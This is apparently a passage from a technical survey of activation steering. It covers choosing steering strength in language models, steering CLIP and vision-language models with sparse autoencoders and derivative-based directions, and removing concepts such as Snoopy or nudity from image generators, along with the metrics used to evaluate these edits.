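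The test used yes-or-no questions about five personas, such as a narcissistic one, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, predictions for steering strengths not used in the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average behaviour. Predictions of how many examples would make the model adopt the persona at a given strength had a correlation of 0.97. A strength that has no effect on a short prompt may therefore dominate the model's behaviour in a long conversation that already pushes it in the same direction, so validation prompts should resemble real use in length as well as subject.

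More steering produced more of the behaviour only up to a strength of about 3 for three of the personas and 1.5 for the other two, although the formula implies that it always would. Well beyond these limits, the probability of a matching answer returned to 50 per cent, the level expected by chance, even with many examples in the prompt.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, explain the reversal by supposing that later layers can read activations reliably only near the region where natural activations lie. They multiply the effect of steering by a validity factor D(α), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the activation leaves that region:

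log(p / (1 − p)) = (aα + β)D(α) + b

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−k)

Preference is measured by comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers, one with the concept and one without. For small α, D is close to 1 and the log-odds rise in a straight line, as in the belief account. At larger α the curve bends and then flattens. The combined probability of the two answers measures general usefulness, or utility, which is modeled with D alone. Utility peaks near α = 0 and declines in both directions.

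Both curves fit well for steering vectors in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with an average R² between 0.96 and 0.98 for preference and 0.98 or 0.99 for utility. But the preference curve can fit many smooth shapes because it has up to nine adjustable constants, with α₀, L and k allowed to differ for positive and negative strengths. The belief account has four constants and predicted strengths that it hadn't been fitted to. The utility measure also counts a sensible answer as a loss if it is worded differently.

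The validity account describes more of the range, but the cause it proposes is less certain. Xu, Wu and colleagues use the model's outputs to estimate the effect of leaving the usual region, and do not measure how far activations move from it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that normalisation alone would also flatten the curve at high strength. The distance also depends on more than an activation's length. Aparin and Gaintseva found that two steering methods that both preserve this length affected text quality differently.

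### Calibrating and diagnosing an edit

Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend choosing the strength α in two steps. The first is to find the largest α at which the text is still coherent and depends on the prompt. The second is to pick the α below that limit that most increases the concept's presence in the text while keeping the loss of quality within a set bound. This loss could be measured as a rise in prediction error or a drop on a capability benchmark.

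Hundia and colleagues applied a similar limit to open answers, keeping a combination of layer and strength only if more than 28 of 32 validation answers were at least moderately fluent. Without this filter, the language model grading the answers might mistake gibberish for successful steering towards hallucination. Checking the training activations can't replace grading the outputs, because in open answers the position of the answer's activation along the steering vector did not reliably show whether steering had worked.

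Always picking the most probable next token, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* does, prevents random sampling from causing differences between runs. The paper also includes a run at α = 0 to detect changes caused by the software. Answer length is also worth recording. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering towards compassion lengthened answers from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens at strengths of 4 and above, while steering towards honesty left the length stable.

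The settings interact, so the table gives the first thing to check for each symptom, not a certain diagnosis.

| Symptom | Setting to check | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| No effect before the text breaks down | Layer | Try other layers, then another vector |
| The concept appears at the edited layer but not at later ones | Number of layers | Edit a range of layers |
| Only the opening words change | Layer or tokens | Move to an earlier layer or include generated tokens |
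| The effect wears off during a long answer | Tokens | Edit generated tokens as well |
| One word or punctuation mark repeats | Strength | Lower α |
| Different prompts get nearly the same answer | Strength | Lower α, or edit fewer tokens or layers |
| The topic drifts even at low strength | None of the three | Rebuild the vector from better-matched examples |
| Short prompts work but long conversations overshoot | Strength | Recalibrate on long conversations |

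## Steering image encoders and vision-language models

In an image model, the tokens to edit are mostly patches of a picture, so a researcher can steer one object without editing the rest of the scene, and can easily check whether the edit lost information. For example, after an edit changes a model's answer about a taxi's color from yellow to pink, the researcher can test whether the model still identifies the object as a taxi and still describes it as parked. An edit is specific if the answers about other attributes stay the same.

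### Where to make the edit

CLIP's image encoder processes the image patches along with a summary token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image. After the last layer, the encoder converts only this token into the final embedding, which CLIP compares with the text. An edit to a patch can therefore change the label only if a later attention step carries its effect into the summary token.

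Editing the final embedding has the simplest effect. Let x be the embedding and t the embedding of a class name, both of length 1. After adding αv, the score for that class is

(x·t + αv·t) / ‖x + αv‖

The denominator is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The edit adds αv·t to each class's numerator, whatever the picture shows. Suppose a photograph scores 0.28 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cat", while v·t is 0.1 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat". The label changes to "cat" once α exceeds 0.3, and a clearer photograph of a dog needs a larger α.

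A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into patch tokens, a small network called the projector converts them into vectors that a language model can read, and the language model processes them together with the question. Editing these image tokens before they enter the language model affects the answers to all later questions about the picture, whereas editing the last text token affects only the answer that follows. Steering the encoder's summary token may have no effect. InternVL3.5, one of six small models in Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, drops this token before the projector, so steering it after the last attention step would leave the description unchanged.

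### How many of CLIP's features steer it

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 49,152 features on each layer of a small version of CLIP. To test a feature, they set it to a chosen strength across all patches and recorded how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. They defined the feature's steerability as

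S = average over images of Σ (p′(w) − p(w))²

where p(w) and p′(w) are the probabilities of word w before and after the edit, and the sum runs over all the words. If the original probabilities are small, S is about 1 for a feature that moves all the probability to one word and about 1/n for one that spreads it evenly over n words. A "dragon" feature moved everything to one word, while an "apache" feature spread the probability over "aircraft", "aviation", "rescue" and other words related to helicopters.

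At the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 features had an S above 0.1 when the steering strength was 150. The SAE also covers the summary token, which probably carries most of the effect this late in the network. About 100 features were "perfectly" steerable, moving all the probability to one concept. At full strength, such a feature gives every photograph the same label. A feature with a high S can therefore control the output, but it may not preserve other content when it does.

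Joseph and colleagues also steered with neurons, the individual coordinates of the activation. Steering with a quarter of the features reached about 550 concepts, or 11 per cent of the vocabulary, while steering with a quarter of the neurons reached about 50, or 1 per cent. But a quarter of the neurons is only 192, so neurons reached about 26 concepts per hundred tested and features about 5. The SAE gives access to more concepts because it has 64 times as many features as the model has neurons. The count may include duplicates, since it is the number of features above a threshold, and two features could promote the same word.

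### Suppressing a misleading cue

A classifier can rely on a cue that often accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. Joseph and colleagues tried to remove blond hair as a cue for classifying celebrity faces as male or female (the CelebA dataset), and the background as a cue for classifying birds as land birds or waterbirds (Waterbirds). For each cue, they found the features that were stronger on pictures with it and set those features to zero, one layer at a time.

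Zeroing the chosen features raised accuracy in the worst-performing group on CelebA from 77.8 to 81.1 per cent, or to 86.7 per cent when accuracy in other groups was allowed to fall by up to 4 points during tuning. On Waterbirds it rose from 22.4 to 24.6 per cent, or to 36.6 per cent with the same allowance. Overall accuracy rose slightly in all four cases. Zeroing random features had almost no effect on the worst group. Zeroing neurons chosen in the same way raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 80.6 per cent at most and did not change it on Waterbirds.

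The smaller gain on CelebA is weak evidence because it comes from the best of twelve layers and several SAEs, and it may be a gain of only six faces. The percentages fit a worst group of 180 faces, which would give that number. On Waterbirds, even 36.6 per cent is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers, so the background evidently still misled the model.

Suppression worked better against misleading text. CLIP may classify a photograph as a tiger because someone has written "tiger" on it. Joseph and colleagues zeroed 495 features that responded to added text and tested the altered model on three sets of such photographs, the third made by Joanna Materzyńska and colleagues. Joseph's group compared their method with Defense-Prefix, an earlier one that inserts a learned token before the class name.

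| Accuracy (%) | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Text features set to zero | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

On its own, the SAE edit beats Defense-Prefix on only one of the three sets, but the two methods combine well. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points. This measures only object recognition, so the edit could still have damaged CLIP's ability to read useful text, such as a shop sign.

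### Steering without labels

Choosing which features to suppress requires pictures labelled with the cue. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, avoid labels by amplifying every feature that is active on a picture. They edit CLIP's summary token after the last layer:

h′ = h + α(ĥ − b₀) = h + α(h − b₀) − αe

Here ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction, b₀ its constant vector and e the reconstruction error. The edit then restores the original length. Because b₀ is close to the average activation, the edit moves each picture's activation away from that average and exaggerates what is distinctive about the picture.

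Steering by adding to the original activation raised accuracy in all six combinations of three datasets and two CLIP models, by 0.9 to 4.1 points. The SAEs were trained on unlabelled pictures from the same dataset. Replacing the summary token with its SAE reconstruction lowered accuracy in all six, by 0.5 to 20.3 points. The reconstruction therefore leaves out information that CLIP needs for classification, and adding to the original activation keeps that information.

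The gain may not depend on the features. If the reconstruction were perfect, e would be zero, and h′ would equal h minus a fixed fraction of b₀, up to rescaling. This would roughly amount to lowering the score of every class the average picture resembles, which doesn't require an SAE. Subtracting the average activation directly would be a useful control.

The method can reduce accuracy when the SAE reconstructs a picture badly. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on all three datasets and applied it to six others. Accuracy fell from 24.9 to 18.6 per cent on aircraft and from 51.8 to 45.8 per cent on scenes. They then skipped steering whenever the SAE's squared reconstruction error was too large relative to the picture's squared distance from the average. This prevented nearly all of the loss, but mostly by leaving pictures unsteered. At one threshold, they steered fewer than 6 per cent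 of the pictures in five of the six new datasets.

They also tested how much better selective amplification could do. For each test picture, they found 50 similar training pictures, used the true labels to separate one class from the rest, and steered along the difference between the two groups' features. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, rose by up to 21.4 points. The same subtraction on plain CLIP activations gained 20.2 points in that case and beat the SAE version on Tiny-ImageNet with both CLIP models, so most of the improvement came from the labels.

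### Building in the concepts

An SAE may also lack a feature for the concept a user wants. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) examined an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on the image encoder of the vision-language model LLaVA. It had features for 96 per cent of the concepts in a small visual vocabulary, but only 55 and 73 per cent of those in two larger lists related to ImageNet, the SAE's own training set.

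Steering was measured by giving LLaVA a blank white picture, setting one feature to a high value across all image tokens, and asking for one word describing the picture. That word was then compared with the feature's label. About 19 per cent of features scored above average on both interpretability and steering. The figure would be 17 per cent if the two properties were unrelated, so a feature's interpretability does little to predict whether it will steer.

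Kulkarni and colleagues then deleted the weakest features, leaving 30,000, and added a concept bottleneck, a layer in which each unit stands for a concept named in advance. They trained these units to match CLIP's own scores for the concepts, to help reconstruct the activation, and to preserve each concept in the reconstruction. The average steering score on the blank picture rose from 0.203 to 0.250. The remaining features averaged 0.252 and the new units 0.219, so the rise came from deleting weak features, though the new units supply missing concepts. A blank picture contains almost no information that steering could damage, so the test can't measure specificity. On a real photograph, this procedure would also discard the reconstruction error.

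In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) train CLIP itself to produce sparse features, which avoids reconstruction. They enlarge the final embedding to 55,296 numbers and set negative values to zero, leaving an average of only 0.66 per cent nonzero. Changing one feature leaves the others unchanged until CLIP rescales the embedding.

This model averaged 75.6 per cent on six general classification tests, against 75.1 per cent for an ordinary CLIP model of the same size. It was worse at matching pictures with captions, ranking the right picture first for 43.7 per cent of captions, against 45.5 per cent for the ordinary model. Qin and colleagues suspect that sparse features concentrate on the main subject, while captions often mention several. If so, some information about secondary objects is missing or harder to use before any steering. As a proof of concept, they also trained a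 vision-language model on the sparse features and used those features to steer it.

### Taking directions from text

A text vector worked on images in UniAR, which uses the same weights for text and images. In a model with a separate image encoder, adding the language model's vector for a word such as "pink" to the image tokens mostly fails. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) added the difference between two words' input vectors to the image tokens in Qwen3-VL-4B, which changed the model's answer to the target colour in only 7 per cent of attempts.

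Their own method asks the model a question, such as which word best describes an object's colour, and computes how the answer depends on the image tokens. Let w be the vector that the language model uses to score a word as its next output, and J the matrix of derivatives of the model's late-layer activation with respect to the object's average image token. The direction from yellow to pink is

δ = Jᵀ(w_pink − w_yellow)

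To a first approximation, this is the direction that most increases the score of "pink" relative to "yellow". They average J over a few photographs, which don't need colour labels. They then scale δ to α times the length of the object's average token and add it to every image token on the object. For α below 1, the edit is invertible by the same argument as for the length-scaled edit in the previous section.

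The table shows how often the model gave the target answer at α = 1, for the four most common values of each attribute. The class-average method is the difference of means.

| Direction from | Images per value | Colour | Material | Shape | Activity | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word input vectors | 0 | 7% | 15% | 15% | 4% | 5% |
| Class averages | 256 | 40% | 42% | 35% | 32% | 28% |
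| Linear probe | 256 | 57% | 51% | 43% | 44% | 5% |
| Derivatives of the answer | 16 | 84% | 82% | 86% | 80% | 44% |

The derivatives also worked for colours that weren't used to estimate J, but only 25 per cent of the time. Steering towards "maroon" never worked, because the model writes that word in pieces and the method used only the first, "mar". In four other models, success on the common colours was 70 to 77 per cent.

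Unlike in Sadeghi and Becker's text experiments, the probe steered better than the difference of means, except for object names. One possible reason is that it is hard to find photographs that match in everything but the concept. Yellow objects include many taxis and bananas, so the average yellow object differs from the average red one in more than colour, and a probe partly corrects for that.

### What happens to the other attributes

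A weak edit can look specific just because it changes little, so de Senneville and colleagues adjusted each method's strength until it succeeded 40 per cent of the time. They then asked Qwen3-VL-4B about other attributes before and after steering. The first two columns of numbers cover edits to any of 570 attributes, and the last two cover edits to colour, material, shape or activity.

| Direction from | Unrelated answer flips (any attribute) | Object name changes (any attribute) | Unrelated answer flips (four types) | Object name changes (four types) |
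|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages | 6.3% | 19.7% | 9.5% | 23.1% |
| Linear probe | 6.2% | 16.8% | 5.9% | 10.9% |
| Derivatives of the answer | 2.6% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 8.7% |

Editing an attribute such as colour with class averages changed what the model called the object almost a quarter of the time. Derivatives changed the name much less often, probably because they reach the target with a smaller push and in a direction that the language model uses for the question. But even the best method changed the name in 9 per cent of cases when steering the four attribute types, at a strength where most edits failed. Raising the success rate to 80 per cent takes a stronger push, which may well change more.

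The test counts every changed answer, whether or not it is wrong. The unsteered model answered 83 per cent of the yes-or-no attribute questions correctly, so some unchanged answers were wrong from the start and some changed ones may have been corrections. It can also be hard to decide which attributes are unrelated to the steered one. In one example, the unsteered model described a taxi as moving, based on its blurred appearance. When de Senneville and colleagues removed the blur direction, the model described the taxi as stopped. That is a sensible consequence of the edit, but it would be a side effect under a strict count. When they steered the taxi to look parked without removing the blur, the model invented another cause for the blur.

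Asking a steered model to describe an image freely can reveal changes that specific questions would miss. Theodoridis and colleagues generated pairs of simulated street scenes that differed in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present, and trained linear probes to tell them apart. They used the probes' weights to steer the language model as it described a scene. In their published examples, a pedestrian disappeared from one description, one person became two in another, and a truck's left blinker became its right.

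They conclude that the rest of each description remained accurate, but their examples include exceptions. Removing the pedestrian also turned a stop sign into a yield sign, and doubling a traffic barrel produced "a pair of orange traffic cones". For a driving system, the wrong sign could matter as much as the missing pedestrian. We can't tell from a few selected descriptions how often such errors occur.

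Steering which way a pedestrian or bicycle was facing didn't work, and the probes mostly detected this poorly too. They could detect which side a blinker was lit on only inside the language model. For nearby trucks, probe accuracy jumped from about 10 to 90 within one or two middle layers, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. These probes used an average over all patches, which discards most information about position. Adding one vector to every patch in the encoder is therefore unlikely to move a light from left to right, and the blinker example instead edits a late layer of the language model, including the last text token.

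The pedestrian probes also worked on real close-range photographs, detecting pedestrians with 82 to 98 per cent accuracy and counting them with 62 to 90 per cent. The evidence for spatial concepts comes only from simulated scenes, and all six models have fewer than 4 billion parameters.

Even without steering, a model can fail to use information that its activations contain. For trucks 5 metres away, a probe on InternVL3.5's last layer identified the lit blinker almost perfectly, while the model's answers were close to chance. So if a model answers a question about a blinker wrongly after steering, this does not show that steering removed the information, or even that it made the answer worse.

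## Steering image generators

An image generator makes a picture by running the same network over several denoising steps, so a researcher can choose which step to edit as well as which layer. FLUX.1-dev takes 28 steps, and FLUX.1-schnell, a version trained to work faster, takes 4. A researcher who can edit any of 19 blocks at any of 28 steps has 532 places to choose from. Each step starts from the picture the previous step left, so an early edit can change the whole layout, but by the later steps the picture already has one.

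(Strictly, FLUX.1 is a flow model. Its network predicts which way to move the noisy image instead of predicting the noise itself, but it also works in steps, and researchers steer it in the same way.)

### Text encoder, cross-attention and image stream

The text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token before denoising begins. It runs once, so an edit there affects every denoising step. The edit also can't target one part of the image, because no image exists yet.

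Cross-attention passes information from the prompt to the image patches. The patches supply the queries, and the prompt's tokens supply the keys and values. An edit to the cross-attention output can differ between patches, layers and steps.

The image stream consists of a vector for each image patch, which the model updates as it runs. These vectors hold information from the prompt and from what earlier steps have drawn, so editing them can change more of the picture's content but also damage more of it.

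FLUX.1 uses joint attention instead of separate cross-attention. In its first 19 blocks, text tokens and image patches have separate residual streams, and joint attention passes information between them in both directions. The text tokens therefore change from block to block and from one denoising step to the next, so researchers can edit them at a particular step.

### The cross-attention edit in CASteer

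In *CASteer*, Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025) edit the output of every cross-attention layer. To remove the cartoon dog Snoopy, they start with 50 pairs of prompts such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a small bird). They generate both images of a pair from the same random noise and record the cross-attention outputs at each layer and step. For each layer and step, they average the outputs over patches and pairs, take the difference between the means with and without Snoopy, and scale it to length 1 to get a steering vector s.

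While the model draws a new picture, they change the output c for each patch to

c′ = c − β(s·c)s

With β = 1 this is directional ablation, and with β = 2, their usual setting, it is reflection. The edit adapts to the picture because s·c differs between patches. In their example, s·c was high on the patches that formed Snoopy, low on the rest, and low everywhere in pictures of Pikachu or an ordinary dog.

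Reflection can add a concept to patches that have a negative component along its direction. If s = (1, 0), reflection sends (3, 1) to (−3, 1), as intended, but it also sends (−3, 1) to (3, 1), which adds Snoopy to a patch that had none. The researchers therefore offer a clipped version that edits a patch only if s·c is positive. Clipping avoids the side effect by leaving (−3, 1) unchanged, but both patches then end up at (−3, 1) and can't be told apart from this output, so the edit is no longer invertible. The model as a whole loses less information, because the next layer reads the unedited prompt again.

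Gaintseva and colleagues tested steering with and without clipping on the image generator SANA. They used 4,703 prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and counted nude body parts with an automatic detector. The detector found 91 without steering. At β = 2, it found 9 without clipping and 2 with it. At β = 4, where a component of −3 becomes 9, the count without clipping rose to 21, while the count with clipping stayed at 2.

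### SAE edits of the text encoder and the image stream

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, steer the text encoder with an SAE. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, they trained one with 3,072 features on the tenth of the encoder's twelve layers. To steer, they run a phrase for the concept, such as "A blue car", through the text encoder and then through the SAE. They multiply the resulting feature strengths by λ, decode them, and add the result to the activations x of the user's prompt:

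x′ = x + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x_C)dᵢ

Here x_C is the activations of the concept phrase, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is its decoder direction. A positive λ adds the concept and a negative one removes it. The user's prompt never passes through the SAE, so it picks up no reconstruction error, and subtracting the added vector recovers its original activations. But when removing a concept, the edit subtracts the same amount from every prompt, even those without the concept. The edit also uses every feature that is active on the phrase, so the added vector is roughly λx_C. Comparing the results with those from adding λx_C directly would show how much the SAE contributes.

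On I2P, the share of images with nudity fell from 17.8 per cent to 2.59 per cent at λ = −0.1 and 0.36 per cent at λ = −0.5. Kim and Ghadiyaram had trained the SAE on the same prompts, but the edit also worked on four sets of prompts written to defeat safeguards, where the average fell from 87 to 4 per cent. To check for side effects, they showed 22 people pairs of harmless pictures made with and without the edit. The participants preferred the steered picture 44.7 per cent of the time and the original 44.9 per cent. They were judging visual quality, so they could have preferred a good picture that didn't match its prompt. At high strengths, the edit changed other objects, such as the style of a bench in a winter scene.

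Adding a concept can weaken the effect of the rest of the prompt. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) amplified single SAE features for attributes such as "elderly" or "desert" in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. The CLIP cosine similarity between a picture and its original prompt fell from 0.264 to 0.216 after steering. Some drop is expected because the original prompt doesn't mention the new attribute. But comparing the steered pictures with a prompt that included the attribute raised the similarity only to 0.228, so they probably lost some of the original prompt's content.

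An edit to the image stream can remove a concept where it is applied without removing it from the picture. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) used an SAE to edit one block of SDXL-Turbo, keeping the reconstruction error, to remove each of 20 kinds of object. Baker increased the strength until a linear probe on the block's activations missed at least 95 per cent of the patches it had previously recognised, or the strength reached a fixed limit. A separate classifier still found the object in 32 per cent of the finished pictures. Baker points out that later blocks and the text can put the object back. Choosing the strength by testing generated pictures instead cut the figure to 17 per cent. SAeUron, an earlier way of selecting the features, cut it to 6 per cent, and the classifier still recognised 98 per cent of the other objects.

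Baker also used the selected features to insert objects, adding their decoder directions only where another object stood. At the best setting, the classifier's score for the new object changed 2.6 times as much as its average score for the other 19 objects. The ratio doesn't include the sign of the change, so it measures how targeted the edit was but not how often the object appeared.

### What the image metrics measure

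CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of a picture and a text, usually multiplied by 100. It measures how well the picture matches the text. After removing a concept, researchers want a low score for that concept and an unchanged score for everything else.

FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares two sets of pictures. An image classifier turns each picture into a vector, and the metric compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the two sets:

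‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Papers use the name FID whether the second set is real photographs or the same model's unedited pictures. A low FID indicates realistic pictures when the comparison is with real photographs, but when it is with unedited pictures, a low FID indicates that the edit changed the set little.

Perceptual distance, usually measured with LPIPS, compares two individual pictures. LPIPS runs both through a vision network and measures how much the network's activations differ at each position. A low value means the pictures look alike.

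None of these metrics alone can show that information survived. CLIP score is mostly insensitive to details the text doesn't mention. When Gaintseva and colleagues removed Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, pictures of a "legislator" changed, with an FID of 40.9 from the unedited pictures, but their CLIP score stayed at 61.0.

FID doesn't measure whether each picture matches its prompt. Shuffling a set of pictures among their prompts would leave nearly every picture with the wrong prompt, but the FID from the original set would be exactly zero. Realism can improve while the match with the prompt gets worse. With the clipped edit for nudity, FID from real photographs improved from 14.0 to 13.0 on ordinary captions, while CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 31.1.

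Perceptual distance does compare matching pictures, but it doesn't weight differences by how much they matter. It may score moving a person to the left as a bigger change than removing their wedding ring. All three metrics are computed only from the output, so they can at most measure whether behaviour is preserved.

*SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) removed glasses from pictures of people, and its metrics gave conflicting results. At the highest steering strength, the share of pictures with glasses fell from 93 to 52 per cent. CLIP score rose slightly, from 30.7 to 31.3, which on its own would suggest that the edit left everything else alone, but FID from the unedited pictures reached 104. LPIPS outside the edited region, averaged over glasses, hats and smiles, rose from 0.27 at the lowest strength to 0.54 at the highest, where about half the pictures still contained the target.

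### When an edit works

SHIFT steers the text tokens of FLUX.1 after each of the 19 blocks. It subtracts a scaled steering vector from each token's vector, then rescales the result to the original length. This step can be undone if the strength is fixed and the subtracted vector is shorter than the token's vector. SHIFT also edits the pooled embedding, a single CLIP vector for the whole prompt. FLUX.1 combines this embedding with the step number and uses the result to adjust every block.

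Steering a block's output can change more than steering only what the block adds. Suppose a text token enters a block as X⁻ without the concept and X⁺ with it, and the block adds R⁻ or R⁺ respectively. Steering only what the block adds can at best produce X⁻ + R⁺, which still lacks the difference between X⁻ and X⁺. Steering the block's output can produce X⁺ + R⁺, the state that the prompt with the concept would have given.

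Konovalova and colleagues tested when steering works by editing the blocks at only some of FLUX.1-schnell's four steps, which they number from 0, to remove Snoopy from its pictures. They ran the same edit on prompts for Mickey Mouse to look for side effects.

| Steps at which the blocks were edited | Snoopy CLIP score | Mickey CLIP score | Mickey FID from unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering at all | 28.0 | 26.7 | – |
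| All four | 18.7 | 26.5 | 51.7 |
| 0 and 1 | 18.8 | 26.5 | 51.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 26.5 | 26.6 | 25.2 |
| None, pooled embedding only | 26.5 | 26.6 | 25.0 |

Editing steps 0 and 1 had almost as much effect as editing all four steps, while editing steps 2 and 3 had no more effect than changing the pooled embedding alone. The side effects on Mickey followed the same pattern, so late steering has smaller side effects only because it has hardly any effect at all.

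Konovalova and colleagues connect this to how long the text drives the picture. They cite an analysis of FLUX.1-schnell by Artyom Mazur and two of the SHIFT researchers, in which the share contributed by features in the text stream fell from 89.9 per cent at step 0 to 5.4 per cent at step 3. By then the image patches already contain the information for the dog, so removing Snoopy from the text tokens no longer removes him from the picture.

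A poor fit between the vector and the late steps could also contribute. The vector came from step 0, and the vectors from steps 2 and 3 differed most from it in direction. Using a separate vector for each step gave the same score of 18.7, but those runs also edited steps 0 and 1, and editing those two alone was sufficient. Editing only steps 2 and 3 with their own vectors would distinguish between the two explanations.

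The result applies only to edits of the text tokens. Editing the image stream might still work at a late step, since the dog is represented there by then. The result also comes from a four-step model, so it doesn't establish which of FLUX.1-dev's 28 steps matter. However, vectors transfer between the two models. Nudity vectors from FLUX.1-schnell's first step, applied at every step of FLUX.1-dev, reduced nudity detections from 605 to 156, compared with 152 using FLUX.1-dev's own vectors.

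The choice of blocks also mattered. Steering roughly the first third of the 19 blocks at every step lowered the Snoopy score to 21.7, the middle third to 24.9 and the last third to 26.2.

### Removing Snoopy and keeping Mickey

Snoopy and Mickey are a useful pair because they are different characters with much in common. The table shows Gaintseva and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They compare CASteer with SPM, DoCo and ESD, which train the model or an added part to forget Snoopy. The table's CLIP scores are on a different scale from SHIFT's, so only changes within each table are comparable.

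| Method | Snoopy CLIP score | Mickey CLIP score | Mickey FID from unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78.5 | 74.7 | – |
| Subtracting a constant 2s | 72.7 | 70.7 | 141.1 |
| CASteer, β = 2 | 45.8 | 70.4 | 93.0 |
| CASteer, β = 2, clipped | 48.5 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| SPM | 60.9 | 74.4 | 22.1 |
| DoCo | 49.1 | 74.4 | 31.1 |
| ESD | 48.3 | 58.0 | 121.0 |

Subtracting the same vector from every patch removed little of Snoopy and changed Mickey more than any other method did, although the test covered only two strengths. CASteer removed Snoopy far better by adapting to each patch, but it still changed Mickey somewhat. The FID was 81 for SpongeBob, 38 for Pikachu and 32 for a dog, so the vector may contain something that Snoopy shares with certain cartoon characters. The prompt pairs would explain this, because "junco, with Snoopy" adds features common to cartoon characters as well as those specific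 to Snoopy. Using "junco, with Mickey" as the contrasting prompt might remove the shared part.

Human judges saw a similar trade-off. They found Snoopy in 44 per cent of SPM's pictures, 3 per cent of CASteer's and none of those from Receler, a trained method like SPM. They also ranked the pictures by how much of Mickey remained, from 1 for the most to 3 for the least. SPM averaged 1.05, CASteer 2.22 and Receler 2.73.

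DoCo is the best choice by these numbers, since it removed about as much of Snoopy as the clipped CASteer did and left Mickey almost untouched. CASteer did better when the prompt didn't name the character. The researchers used each method to remove Mickey, then asked for "a mouse from Disneyland". In the published examples, Mickey often still appeared with DoCo and SPM, but mostly didn't with CASteer. On prompts of this kind, human judges thought CASteer removed Mickey better than SPM in 84 per cent of cases, and that SPM did better in 2 per cent. A method that reacts mainly to a character's name will leave other pictures alone, including pictures of that character when the prompt describes him another way.

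SHIFT also lowered the Mickey score much less than the Snoopy score. At the strength that Konovalova and colleagues used for their main comparison, the Snoopy score fell by 13.6 points and the Mickey score by 1.3. The small Mickey loss is probably real, because the score varied by about half a point between random seeds and the scores of all five concepts they wanted to keep went down.

### Where the edits fail

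CASteer can change a picture's layout or the identity of the person in it when it edits most of the cross-attention layers. Editing only the last 36 layers of SDXL changed less. It still removed Van Gogh's style, and the average perceptual distance for other artists' styles fell from 0.19 to 0.12. But it wasn't enough to remove Snoopy, whose CLIP score fell from 74.3 to 57.2, compared with 48.7 when CASteer edited every layer. Removing a character therefore seems to need some of the layers that also set the layout.

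Too strong an edit ruins the image. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, raising β from 2 to 4 increased the FID against real photographs from 13 to 51, though the same change did little harm in SDXL. Gaintseva and colleagues also tried their method outside cross-attention and got images unlike anything the model normally produces. Baker's edits show that the image stream can be steered, so the problem is probably with applying this particular edit there.

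An edit can also remove more than its target. SHIFT scales the edit's strength by the similarity between the prompt and the concept's name, up to a cap. Without the cap, removing nudity sometimes removed the whole person, so the picture no longer matched the prompt.

Scaling the edit by similarity to a name could also let the concept return when a prompt words it differently. Konovalova and colleagues tested this with phrases such as "Charlie Brown's dog". The edit lowered the Snoopy score from 24.6 to 17.0 for this phrase and from 28.0 to 14.4 for "Snoopy" itself, so it still worked but less strongly. On I2P, they estimate that detections of nudity fell by 90 per cent for the 72 prompts that referred to it explicitly and by 73 per cent for the rest, which accounted for 146 of the 152 remaining detections. They did not test prompts optimised to get around the edit.

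## Testing whether the concept changed or only the answer

An edit that removes Snoopy from a picture clearly controls the output, but we can't tell how from the output alone. Suppose a model is keeping a running count, which is now 4, and the next instruction is "add 2". We edit an activation, and the model answers 7 instead of 6. The edit may have changed the stored count from 4 to 5, or it may have pushed the model towards "7" whatever the count. Changing the instruction to "add 3" separates the two explanations, because the model will answer 8 if the stored count is now 5 but will still answer 7 if the edit only favours "7".

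### Controls for a causal claim

The simplest control replaces the steering vector with a random vector of equal length, to check whether any vector of that size would have changed the answer. This test is easy to pass because a random vector barely overlaps with the directions the later layers use. A vector built for an unrelated task is a stricter control.

If researchers claim that a particular subspace (a small set of directions) holds the concept, an equally large edit outside it should not produce the same answer as an edit inside it. If it does, the model either also stores the concept elsewhere or can reach that answer without it.

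Researchers can also compare the edit with a natural change by running the model on an input that has the target concept and measuring how far the activation moves. If steering mimics the change that such an input causes, then an edit of that size should be enough to change the answer, and so should transplanting the natural activation itself.

These controls don't show what the model does with the edited value. Testing that requires a later operation whose result depends on the value, like the addition in the example.

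### Editing a stored state

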